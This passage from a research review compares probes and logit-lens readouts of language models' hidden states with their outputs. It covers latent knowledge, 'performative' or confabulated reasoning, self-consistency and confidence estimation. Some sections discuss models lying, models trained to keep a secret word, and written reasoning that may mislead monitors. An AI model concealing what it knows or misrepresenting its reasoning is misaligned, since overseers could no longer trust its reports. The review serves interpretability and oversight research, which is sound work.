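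A weighted average of probe and query was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, the query scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. This suggests that the output contains some information the probe misses, and is not just a distorted copy of what the probe reads.

CREAK was the exception, with a substantial number of confident contradictions, but also many cases where the probe was wrong. Querying was about 51% accurate there, no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts would probably have changed the results. A model that answers "true" to nearly everything will make many confident mistakes even if its probabilities still carry some information about which claims are true.

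### Answers lost at a threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a list of premises. Half did. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while a probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964.

The model's own logits for "YES" and "NO" carried information about validity, even though its answers make it look as if it knows much more than it says. The gap between the two logits was always positive, so the model always chose "YES", but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy to 81.0%. The median gap worked equally well as a threshold, and Xie and colleagues use the same idea to balance each layer. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had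 almost the same effect as changing the threshold.

Most of the model's judgement had therefore reached the output, but a badly placed threshold hid it. The probe outscored the logit gap by 0.076 for this model and by only 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The preference for "YES" was already present in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, so it can't have come from training the model to please its users.

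When Qwen3-0.6B could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8% on the direct answers. A gap between probe and output can therefore disappear when a model can reason at length before answering. This doesn't prove that the reasoning revealed an existing judgement, since the model could have worked out the answer afresh.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This is convincing for studies that compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the model's answers. It doesn't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a threshold doesn't change. The probe also beat P(True) on all three models, and P(True) is close to the logit gap that Villuri and colleagues recommend as a baseline.

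The difference between the probe and the logit gap also depends on the task. Villuri and colleagues asked the same small model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the logit gap 0.587, a larger difference than on the logic problems. With four to six moves, both were close to chance. All of these tasks are artificial, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters.

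### What a probe can learn from its labels

The main objection to this line of work is that a probe may learn from its labels something the model never uses. Suppose a model names the wrong husband for a singer. Its hidden states may still encode the nationality and era of the singer and of each candidate. From a few thousand labelled examples, a probe could learn that spouses tend to share both. It might then rank the real husband first, even if the model has not stored the marriage and never compares the candidates' nationality and era with the singer's.

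Researchers still use probes to measure knowledge directly. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, and reports its average score on the right answers as a measure of the knowledge a model retains. That average doesn't measure how well the probe separates the two, since a probe that gave every answer 0.9, right or wrong, would average 0.9 on the right ones.

One way to measure the effect of labels is to train without them, as CCS does, so that it can't learn a rule of this kind from correct answers. On the same tasks, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for an ordinary probe trained with labels. The 12.5-point gap may be knowledge that CCS failed to find or what the probe learned from the labels.

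Another way is to give the model the same help as the probe by training it on correct answers. When Liu and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL, its answers became more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for word meanings. A probe on T5-large beat the model's answers by 65% to 50%. For Flan-T5-large, whose training included the same task, the probe's lead narrowed from 15 points to 9 (68% to 59%).

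Gekhman and colleagues use the most careful controls for factual knowledge. They removed training questions that overlapped with the test set, so the probe could not memorise the facts. They also trained it on questions the model had answered correctly, because otherwise it might have learned to recognise whether the model knew a subject instead of which answer was right. The probe gave high ranks to answers the model almost never generates, so it can't simply have learned the model's generation probabilities.

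None of this rules out the probe using a general rule, such as matching nationalities. The training examples may also have biased it. The right answers were greedy ones that exactly matched the wording of the reference data, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces more unusual text. The probe may therefore have learned to favour answers that look like entries in the reference data, as all the answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand do.

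Goel and colleagues checked whether their probe had memorised particular problems or kinds of error. Testing it on problems left out of training changed its AUROC by at most 0.003. When they left one kind of error out of training, the AUROC on that kind was still above 0.91. They infer that the probe detects a general state of corruption.

Another result in the same study suggests a simpler explanation. A probe on the average of the prompt's token vectors, taken before the first layer, already had an AUROC of about 0.91. No layer has processed these vectors, so their average can only reflect which tokens are in the prompt. Many of the errors must therefore be detectable from the numbers and units alone. The problems draw their values from small fixed sets, so an unusual number could indicate an error of any kind, and a probe that detected unusual numbers could pass both checks. Probes on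 later layers score higher than 0.91, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from checking the arithmetic.

Villuri and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by removing the premises. A probe given only the conclusion still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for one given both, so much of the signal came from the conclusion's plausibility. But on false conclusions made by swapping the roles of two things in a true one, the scores were 0.592 and 0.915, so the probe given both must have used information from the premises. This is good evidence that the hidden states combine premises and conclusion, which the singer example leaves in doubt.

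In one experiment, Goel and colleagues had the models redo the wrong step, which cut the share of contexts that the probe flagged from almost all to between 32% and 39%. Accuracy did not rise in proportion, which they take as a sign that the feature the probe detects isn't the direct cause of the wrong answers. Alternatively, the new step could have been wrong in a less obvious way, since the models solved few problems even with clean contexts.

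### From disagreement to lying

To lie, a speaker must say something false because of what they believe is true. Saying something false while having the truth stored somewhere is not enough. Disagreement between a probe and an output may show that the model represents the truth, but it gives no evidence about whether that representation led the model to make the false statement.

In the Sting example, the name of his band may push the model towards "yes", while what the model has learned about his career supports "no". If the band's name determines the output, the model has made a mistake and failed to use the relevant information. The probe would disagree with the output in the same way if the model were lying.

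Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the hidden state so that the model represents Sting as a police officer, while leaving everything else alone. If the model was lying about his job, it should switch its answer to "no", because its false answer depends on what it represents as true. If the band's name misled it, it should still answer "yes". Activation patching could make this change if the researchers can isolate the right part of the hidden state.

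Even a model that switched its answer might not be deceiving anyone. A model told to answer every question incorrectly would pass the test, but it would not fool the person who gave the instruction. Liu and colleagues note that human deception involves a view of what the other person believes, and they say GPT2-XL and GPT-J can't form one. They describe confident disagreement as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another. "Necessary" is too strong, because a linear probe can miss a belief that the model stores in a more complicated form.

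UnifiedQA's wrong answers after misleading examples also have an explanation that doesn't involve deception. The model may have continued the pattern in its prompt, as GPT-J did when Halawi and colleagues gave it mislabelled reviews.

A model's behaviour can sometimes provide evidence that it uses information it withholds. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to keep a secret word. To check that the training had worked, they asked each model for a hint that would help someone guess the word without stating it, and had GPT-4 rate how well 1,000 of these hints fitted the word. A model that gives good hints must be using the word to produce them, which a successful probe alone could not establish.

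Tests for concealed knowledge also have a limit that better probes would not remove. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model that sincerely holds a false or harmful view shows no conflict to detect.

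## Do a reasoning model's internal states match the reasoning it writes?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token has its own hidden states. Researchers can compare these states with the final answer at different points in the response as well as at different layers. If the final answer can already be decoded from the hidden states after the first paragraph, the model may not have needed the reasoning that follows, and that reasoning could mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

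### Three predictions from an unfinished response

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the beginning of its response. They used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B, and repeated the predictions at successive points in the text:

- An attention probe takes one layer's hidden states for every token so far, averages them with learned weights, and gives each of the four answer options a probability.
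- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model pick a letter immediately.
- A monitor, which is a second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), reads only the text so far. It names the option the text is heading for, or replies "N/A" if it can't tell.

All three predict the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. The attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU questions. A linear probe on a single token's hidden state was right 31.9% of the time, not much better than the 28.2% for an attention probe trained on random labels. The answer is probably readable at only some tokens, so a probe at one arbitrary position would usually miss it.

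Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. They informally define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the probe or forced answers and the monitor. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

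Their numerical measure, the performativity rate, is how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises over a response than the probe's. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%. With position in the response running from 0 to 1, the average slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, so the performativity rate is 0.50.

| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
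|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate can be near zero even when the probe can read information that the text doesn't reveal. If the probe rose from 40% to 80% and the monitor from 20% to 60%, the rate would be zero, though the probe stayed 20 points ahead. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1.

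The gap also depends on the monitor's instructions, which are to avoid solving the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. This is sensible for measuring what the text reveals, but a less cautious reader would often guess the answer to an easy question sooner.

### How early an answer appears

The GPQA-Diamond results could partly reflect weaker probes, since Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU. On GPQA-Diamond, the DeepSeek-R1 probe averaged 67.8% and the GPT-OSS-120B probe 50.7%. Weaker probes are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because forced answering needs no training and showed the same difference between benchmarks.

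Model size also affects how early a probe can predict the final answer. On MMLU, a probe could do so early in DeepSeek-R1's responses, while the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output started near chance and improved mostly in the second half. Larger models probably recall more answers without working them out. *MicroLens* (2026) reports an early answer even on a question that requires two facts. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a logit lens at the question mark ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34, before the model had written any reasoning or mentioned Australia.

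On arithmetic problems, however, a model may not be able to give the answer until it has written out more of its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen2.5 models after the first step of their solutions to GSM8K problems. Among the problems they eventually solved, the models could give the right answer at that point less than 5% of the time. These models are old and small, but the result is some evidence against the idea that written reasoning generally follows an answer the model already has.

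Boppana and colleagues also used their probe to stop responses early. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. In their abstract, they instead report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy". Different confidence thresholds could explain the discrepancy, but the exact savings are uncertain. The early answers come from the probe rather than the model, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to the probe's errors.

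### The final answer or the next word?

A readout may give an option because the model is about to mention it, even if only to reject it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. In Qwen3.5-4B's correct responses, they read the hidden state just before the text first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

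The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6%. A probe for the final answer was still at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, but it reached 85.7% one token before. At least on these puzzles, a high reading could simply mean that the model was about to write the answer.

Han and colleagues then replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another candidate's name in the same response. The model wrote the second name in 70.0% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing.

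The order reversed on MMLU, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option mentioned. This experiment used Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The final-answer probe beat a constant guess of the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points overall, and by 40.2 points before any option letter had appeared in the reasoning. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually gave the model's answer rather than the correct one. This supports Boppana and colleagues' interpretation of their MMLU results, because it shows that such a probe can do more than predict the next option letter mentioned. The model, task, probe and token positions all changed between the two experiments, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

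### Deliberation after apparent commitment

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, general knowledge, object tracking and science. They took a logit-lens probability above 0.3 for the correct answer's token as a sign that the model had committed to that answer.

On average, the lens result matched the text at 61.9% of steps on whether the model had reached the answer. The rate ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, "confabulated steps", made up 58.0% of about 168,000 detections. They describe these as steps where the model has already committed to an answer but keeps producing text that looks like deliberation.

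In one response to a ProsQA question, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation gave the answer's token a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then traced paths between the items for more than 30 further steps.

The 58.0% figure is limited evidence of early commitment, because a step can be labeled confabulated without it. The label applies if the lens and text disagree and the lens probability has changed by less than 0.02. For example, a step would qualify if the text had already mentioned the correct answer but the lens gave that answer's token a steady probability of 0.01, even though the model would show no sign of commitment.

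This probably happens often. About 85% of confabulated steps came from responses in which the lens did not register the answer two or more steps before it appeared in the text. On MMLU-Pro the figure was 99.4%, and the lens registered the answer, on average, after it appeared in the text. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model retrieving an answer before writing its reasoning, but by their own definition the order is reversed. In one mathematics response, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that an expression was at least 16, while the lens gave the answer, 16, a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

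On ProsQA, a high lens reading may mean only that the model is about to write one of the invented names used as answers, such as "wumpus" or "impus". Li and colleagues' examples suggest that the lens tracks only a fragment such as "ump", which many of the names share. The models almost never gave the right answer without written reasoning but solved over 94% of the problems with it, so it would be strange if they had settled on the right answer at the first step.

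Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. At 32 billion parameters, this training reduced the share of confabulated steps from 57.6% to 37.4% and raised the share of confident contradictions between lens and text from 7.1% to 28.9%. A measure of total mismatch may therefore miss changes in the type of mismatch, though the problems with the labels apply here too.

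### Confident answers that later change

An answer that a probe can read from a model's internal states may be a guess that the model later checks. Boppana and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-R1, which had to choose the output of a line of Python 3 code. From the beginning, the probe predicted an answer based on Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model considered how the two versions differ, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. If the researchers had stopped the response at 90% confidence, they would have treated the first answer as final.

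Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured such changes by forcing an answer after every sentence of the model's reasoning. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science questions. They call a confident forced answer that differs from the final one a "mid-guess", and the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence the "commitment boundary". For GPT-OSS-20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the final answer usually emerged suddenly.

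On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B's mid-guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and responses that contained them were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the forced answer almost always matched the final one. Gemma typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, while GPT-OSS-20B reached it after 43% to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model's family affects the timing more than the task's difficulty does. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' results, though it appears to conflict with them, because Scalena and colleagues kept only responses where the model could not answer correctly without reasoning. This removes many of the easy questions that gave Boppana and colleagues their highest performativity.

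Mid-guesses also show why it is hard to tell whether a model has committed to an answer while it is still writing. An early answer counts as a commitment if it survives to the end of the response and as a guess if it changes, and the two can look alike until then.

Boppana and colleagues looked for apparent changes of mind in the text, such as a model writing "Wait" and correcting an earlier step. They say these occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. Their figures show a weaker pattern, since responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout still had about half as many per step as the rest. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, the rates were 0.020 and 0.045 per step, respectively. For GPT-OSS-120B, they were 0.053 and 0.096. The timing of these passages also didn't consistently match that of the probe's shifts.

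### Is the later text idle?

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the later reasoning had no effect, because confirming a correct answer also leaves it unchanged. Suppose a readout finds an early answer in each of 100 responses, and 90 of these answers are right. If the later reasoning corrects five of the ten wrong answers and changes nothing else, the early and final answers match in 95 responses, even though the number of errors has halved.

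Li and colleagues found that the answer never changed during a confabulated step in 314 responses, and they take this as evidence that the model wasn't really verifying anything. But they had selected these steps because the answer's probability barely moved. A step that reversed the answer would have moved the probability and received another label.

Cutting responses short is a better test if it includes cases where the early answer is wrong. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when GPT-OSS-20B had reached its final answer on MATH. Stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the reasoning tokens but kept only 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. When the model was stopped at the first signal, the missing text would have corrected a substantial number of answers, so not all of it was redundant. The accuracy figures are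 net, because later reasoning can also make right answers wrong.

In a different cutting test, Li and colleagues found that stopping at a confabulated step gave higher accuracy than stopping one or two steps away on four benchmarks, by 4.5 to 10.3 percentage points, but made almost no difference on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. They did not compare the shortened responses with complete ones, so the result shows where a cut does least harm, but not what the text after the cut contributed. They also chose the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, which favours that cut.

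Another approach is to corrupt the text and check whether the answer changes. Scalena and colleagues changed half the numbers after the commitment boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems, and the model's answer stayed the same in 72% of cases. When they instead kept only the text up to the boundary and changed half its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27%. The earlier text matters more, but the comparison is uneven because the first condition keeps an intact derivation and the second doesn't. The later text still has some effect, since corrupting it changed 28% of the answers. Some of those changes may come from copying a corrupted answer, because *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models reading a finished solution tend to rely on the stated answer rather than retrace the steps.

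None of these corruption tests gives the model a chance to correct the error. To test whether later reasoning works as a check, researchers could replace a correct early answer with a wrong one and let the model continue writing. If it reaches the correct answer more often than when forced to answer immediately, the later reasoning helps correct errors. If it repeats the wrong answer with the usual phrases about checking, the later reasoning probably isn't a real check.

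In the closest existing experiment, Li and colleagues let the model finish reasoning, then added a prompt to verify each step. They used 40 questions per benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65.0%, so the added text overturned at least nine correct answers. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 0% to 40%, but the starting score was far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Many of the original responses may have failed to give a usable answer, in which case the gain is weak evidence about the effect of checking.

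Researchers can test whether an early decision affects what follows by changing the model's hidden states. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe that could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. This is evidence that the early state influences the decision, but the influence could pass through the written reasoning. Researchers could check for a direct effect by changing the early state while holding the written text fixed.

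## What does the comparison add to scoring only the output?

Comparing layers with the output requires a model's hidden states, a readout and often some labelled examples. Output-only evaluation needs just the text or the final token probabilities, so it works on more models and usually takes less effort. Comparing layers is worthwhile if it catches errors that simpler methods miss, or catches the same errors with fewer resources.

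### Four ways to evaluate the output

Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, is the only method here that compares answers with the truth. It needs known answers, so it can't score a reply to a new question. If a model gets 80% on a medical test, about one in five of its answers to similar questions will be wrong, but the benchmark can't show which ones.

Final token probabilities can score every answer with almost no extra computation, if the provider supplies them. Measuring agreement among sampled answers requires only their text, but for free-text answers it also requires a way to treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. With five answers, the entropy is 0 if all of them mean the same thing and 0.50 nats if one differs.

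The last output-only method asks a model to judge its own earlier answer and checks whether the two responses fit together.

| Evaluation | What it needs | Extra cost per answer | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Questions with known answers | Gives no score for new answers | How often the model is wrong on similar questions |
| Final token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | Almost none | Answers the model is unsure of |
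| Agreement among samples | Text | Several more responses | Answers that change between draws |
| Answer and own judgement | Text | At least one more response | Standards that change between writing and checking |
| Agreement across layers | Hidden states and a readout | From almost none to twice the original computation | Answers that emerge late or replace another answer |

The computation needed to read the layers depends on how much of each distribution the score uses. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, generating one token takes roughly 8 billion multiplications. Applying the unembedding at 31 more layers adds about 16 billion, so computing a deep-thinking ratio over a whole response roughly triples the computation. Comparing only "True" with "False" at the answer token adds about 250,000 multiplications,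 which is negligible. Sampling 40 answers takes 40 times as much computation as generating one.

### When a model approves its own answers

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, apply a concept the same way when they write and when they check. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question in a separate prompt. The score depends only on whether the two responses are consistent, so it needs no answer key.

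Some tests are easier to pass by chance than others. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for this with

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

where $C$ is the raw agreement rate and $p$ the rate expected by chance. Agreement of 80% on a yes-or-no test becomes 0.6. Across 3,951 tests on 491 concepts, the corrected score averaged 0.89 when models judged their own valid example of a concept, but 0.60 when they judged their own list of examples.

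The researchers then measured how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Across 440 pairs of model and medical concept, those with higher agreement had more repeated mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on a medical benchmark (coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036). In their logistic model, raising agreement from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by 1.25, so a rate of 20% would become about 24%.

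This pattern holds only between models. Within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66), so the score can't help a user decide which of a model's answers to trust. The comparison between models includes only ten, and the pattern weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their 12 tests, which checks whether a model endorses its own answer when the reasoning is incomplete. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning may also leave safety warnings out of medical advice, so the pattern could reflect leniency more than general consistency.

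A model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because a model that has learned something false can use that falsehood both to write the answer and to check it. Layers are even less independent of one another than writing and checking are, since each layer starts from the hidden state that the previous one produced.

### Errors that every layer shares

Suppose a 32-layer model must classify the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true or false. The correct answer is "False", because the capital is Canberra.

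| | Most layers agree with the answer | Many layers disagree with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer ("False") | "False" leads in 28 of the 31 intermediate layers | "True" leads up to layer 24, perhaps because Sydney is better known, and later layers correct it |
| Wrong answer ("True") | "True" leads in 28 of the 31 intermediate layers | "False" leads from layer 12 to layer 27, and later layers override it |

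A user who rejects answers with low agreement would catch the overridden answer but also discard the corrected one, and would still accept the wrong answer that most layers share.

The usefulness of the comparison depends on how often the intermediate layers and the output share the same error. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones have high agreement. Keeping only the high-agreement answers raises accuracy from 80% to 86% (72 of 84), but 12 of the 20 errors remain and the user loses eight right answers.

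Output-only scores are likely to miss the same errors. If a model firmly associates "capital of Australia" with Sydney, its final probability for "True" will be high, its samples will repeat the answer, and it may well judge it correct when asked to check.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to train this blind spot away. They fine-tuned ten open-weight models, with a probe on the last hidden state, to predict how much probability the model would give to the right option of a multiple-choice question. They compared these predictions with the model's actual accuracy and with what they call output consistency:

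$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, output consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 0.97. If that option is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question is 0.01.

After training, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy on test questions was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that untrained models stated in words. But on medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and they were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84).

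Yax and colleagues also moved the probe to the middle of the network. The predictions still followed output consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so using an earlier layer did not make confident errors easier to detect. They conclude that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. The experiment covers small models that answered without written reasoning. The predictions did track accuracy near the training data, so a probe with the right labels may catch some confident errors.

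### Where probes beat output scores

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case in *The Confidence Manifold*. They used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which supplies right and wrong answers to each question. They gave the model each answer as text, recorded the hidden state at the answer's last token, and trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. No question appeared in both the training and test data. The table shows the AUROC for the four models on which they compared the probe with other scores.

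| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The three output-based scores range from 0.44 to 0.64, and the trained probe's scores range from 0.80 to 0.94. Training on labels doesn't account for the whole difference on the two larger models, because CCS, which is trained without correct answers, reached 0.80 and 0.85 on them.

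On ordinary question sets the gap nearly closes. For this comparison, Cho and colleagues replaced the probe with an even simpler rule. They reduced each hidden state to a few numbers chosen with the help of the labels, then computed the average for right answers, $\mu_c$, and for wrong answers, $\mu_i$. A new answer with the reduced state $x$ receives the score

$$\frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

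which is higher the closer $x$ lies to the average right answer. At a distance of 1 from that average and 2 from the other, the score is 0.73. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2-7B:

| Score | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Distance to the two averages | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

On science questions, fact-checking claims and common-sense questions, asking the model whether an answer is right, a method called P(True), works about as well as reading its hidden states. P(True) fails on TruthfulQA because the questions are designed to draw out confident mistakes. Reading hidden states works much better there in both comparisons, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain because P(True) scores 0.64 for the same model in one and 0.48 in the other.

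It's less certain that the probe detects truth. GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters and little factual knowledge, yet its probe reached 0.80, so right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA may differ in style. Cho and colleagues ruled out length as the main cue. They also tested the probe on paraphrased answers, where it still reached 0.926. But the paraphrases only added openings such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put" and kept the answer's own wording, so a probe that relied on typical phrasing would also have scored well.

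Probes transferred poorly between datasets. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three other question sets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. These results fit Yax and colleagues' finding that a model's predictions of its own accuracy are reliable only on questions similar to the training questions. A user who wants to catch misconceptions would need labelled examples of similar misconceptions.

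These probes also measure something different from agreement across layers. In the Sydney example, a logit lens could give "True" at every layer while a trained probe gives "False" from the same hidden states. Cho and colleagues' results support adding labelled hidden-state data to an evaluation. They did not compute an agreement score, so their results don't show that counting matching layers would catch the same errors.

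### Internal states with no answer to compare

Some researchers use hidden states to describe a model without asking whether a particular answer is right. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, computed three numbers from unlabelled text for eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One is the lowest average entropy that the next-token distribution reaches as the prompt gets longer. The other two, effective rank and participation ratio, measure how widely hidden states spread across the available directions. The participation ratio is

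$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac1K\,\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the hidden states along one of $K$ perpendicular directions. If two directions have equal variance, the ratio is 1. If one has nine times the variance of the other, it is 0.61.

Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B had a much lower participation ratio and effective rank. Chakraborty and colleagues take this to mean that the two models use different internal strategies. The difference isn't enough to show that, because models can spread variance differently for many reasons, including the scale of a few entries in the hidden state.

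The link between the three measures and benchmark performance is weak. Of their nine correlations with three benchmarks, only the one between entropy and BBH was significant (p = 0.03, not adjusted for running nine tests). If nine independent tests had no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 37%. All nine correlations were negative, which could point to a real pattern, but model size may explain it. Larger models generally did better on the benchmarks and had lower minimum entropy, which had a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

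The entropy measure comes from the model's ordinary next-token distribution, so the only significant correlation uses no hidden states. The other two measures could help engineers notice that two models differ internally, but they can't identify a wrong answer because neither takes correctness into account.

### Combining hidden states with several responses

Hidden states and sampling can also work together. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, started from ordinary voting and added a bonus for answers whose supporting responses have similar hidden states. Each answer $a$ gets the score

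$$V_a = \lambda s_a + (1-\lambda) f_a$$

where $f_a$ is the share of responses that give the answer, and $s_a$ is the average cosine similarity between those responses' hidden states at one layer, just before the model states its choice. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose seven of 12 responses answer A with a similarity of 0.70, and five answer B with a similarity of 0.95. A plain vote gives A. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.68, so B wins.

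This method compares responses with each other at one depth, so it doesn't measure agreement between layers and the output. As a control, Jiang and colleagues built a version that replaces the hidden states with a separate language model's judgement of whether the written responses support each other. The table shows each version's gain over plain voting in percentage points. The "sparse" version first passes the hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses it as a small number of active features.

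| Model | Text only | Hidden states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.06 | 1.84 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.07 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

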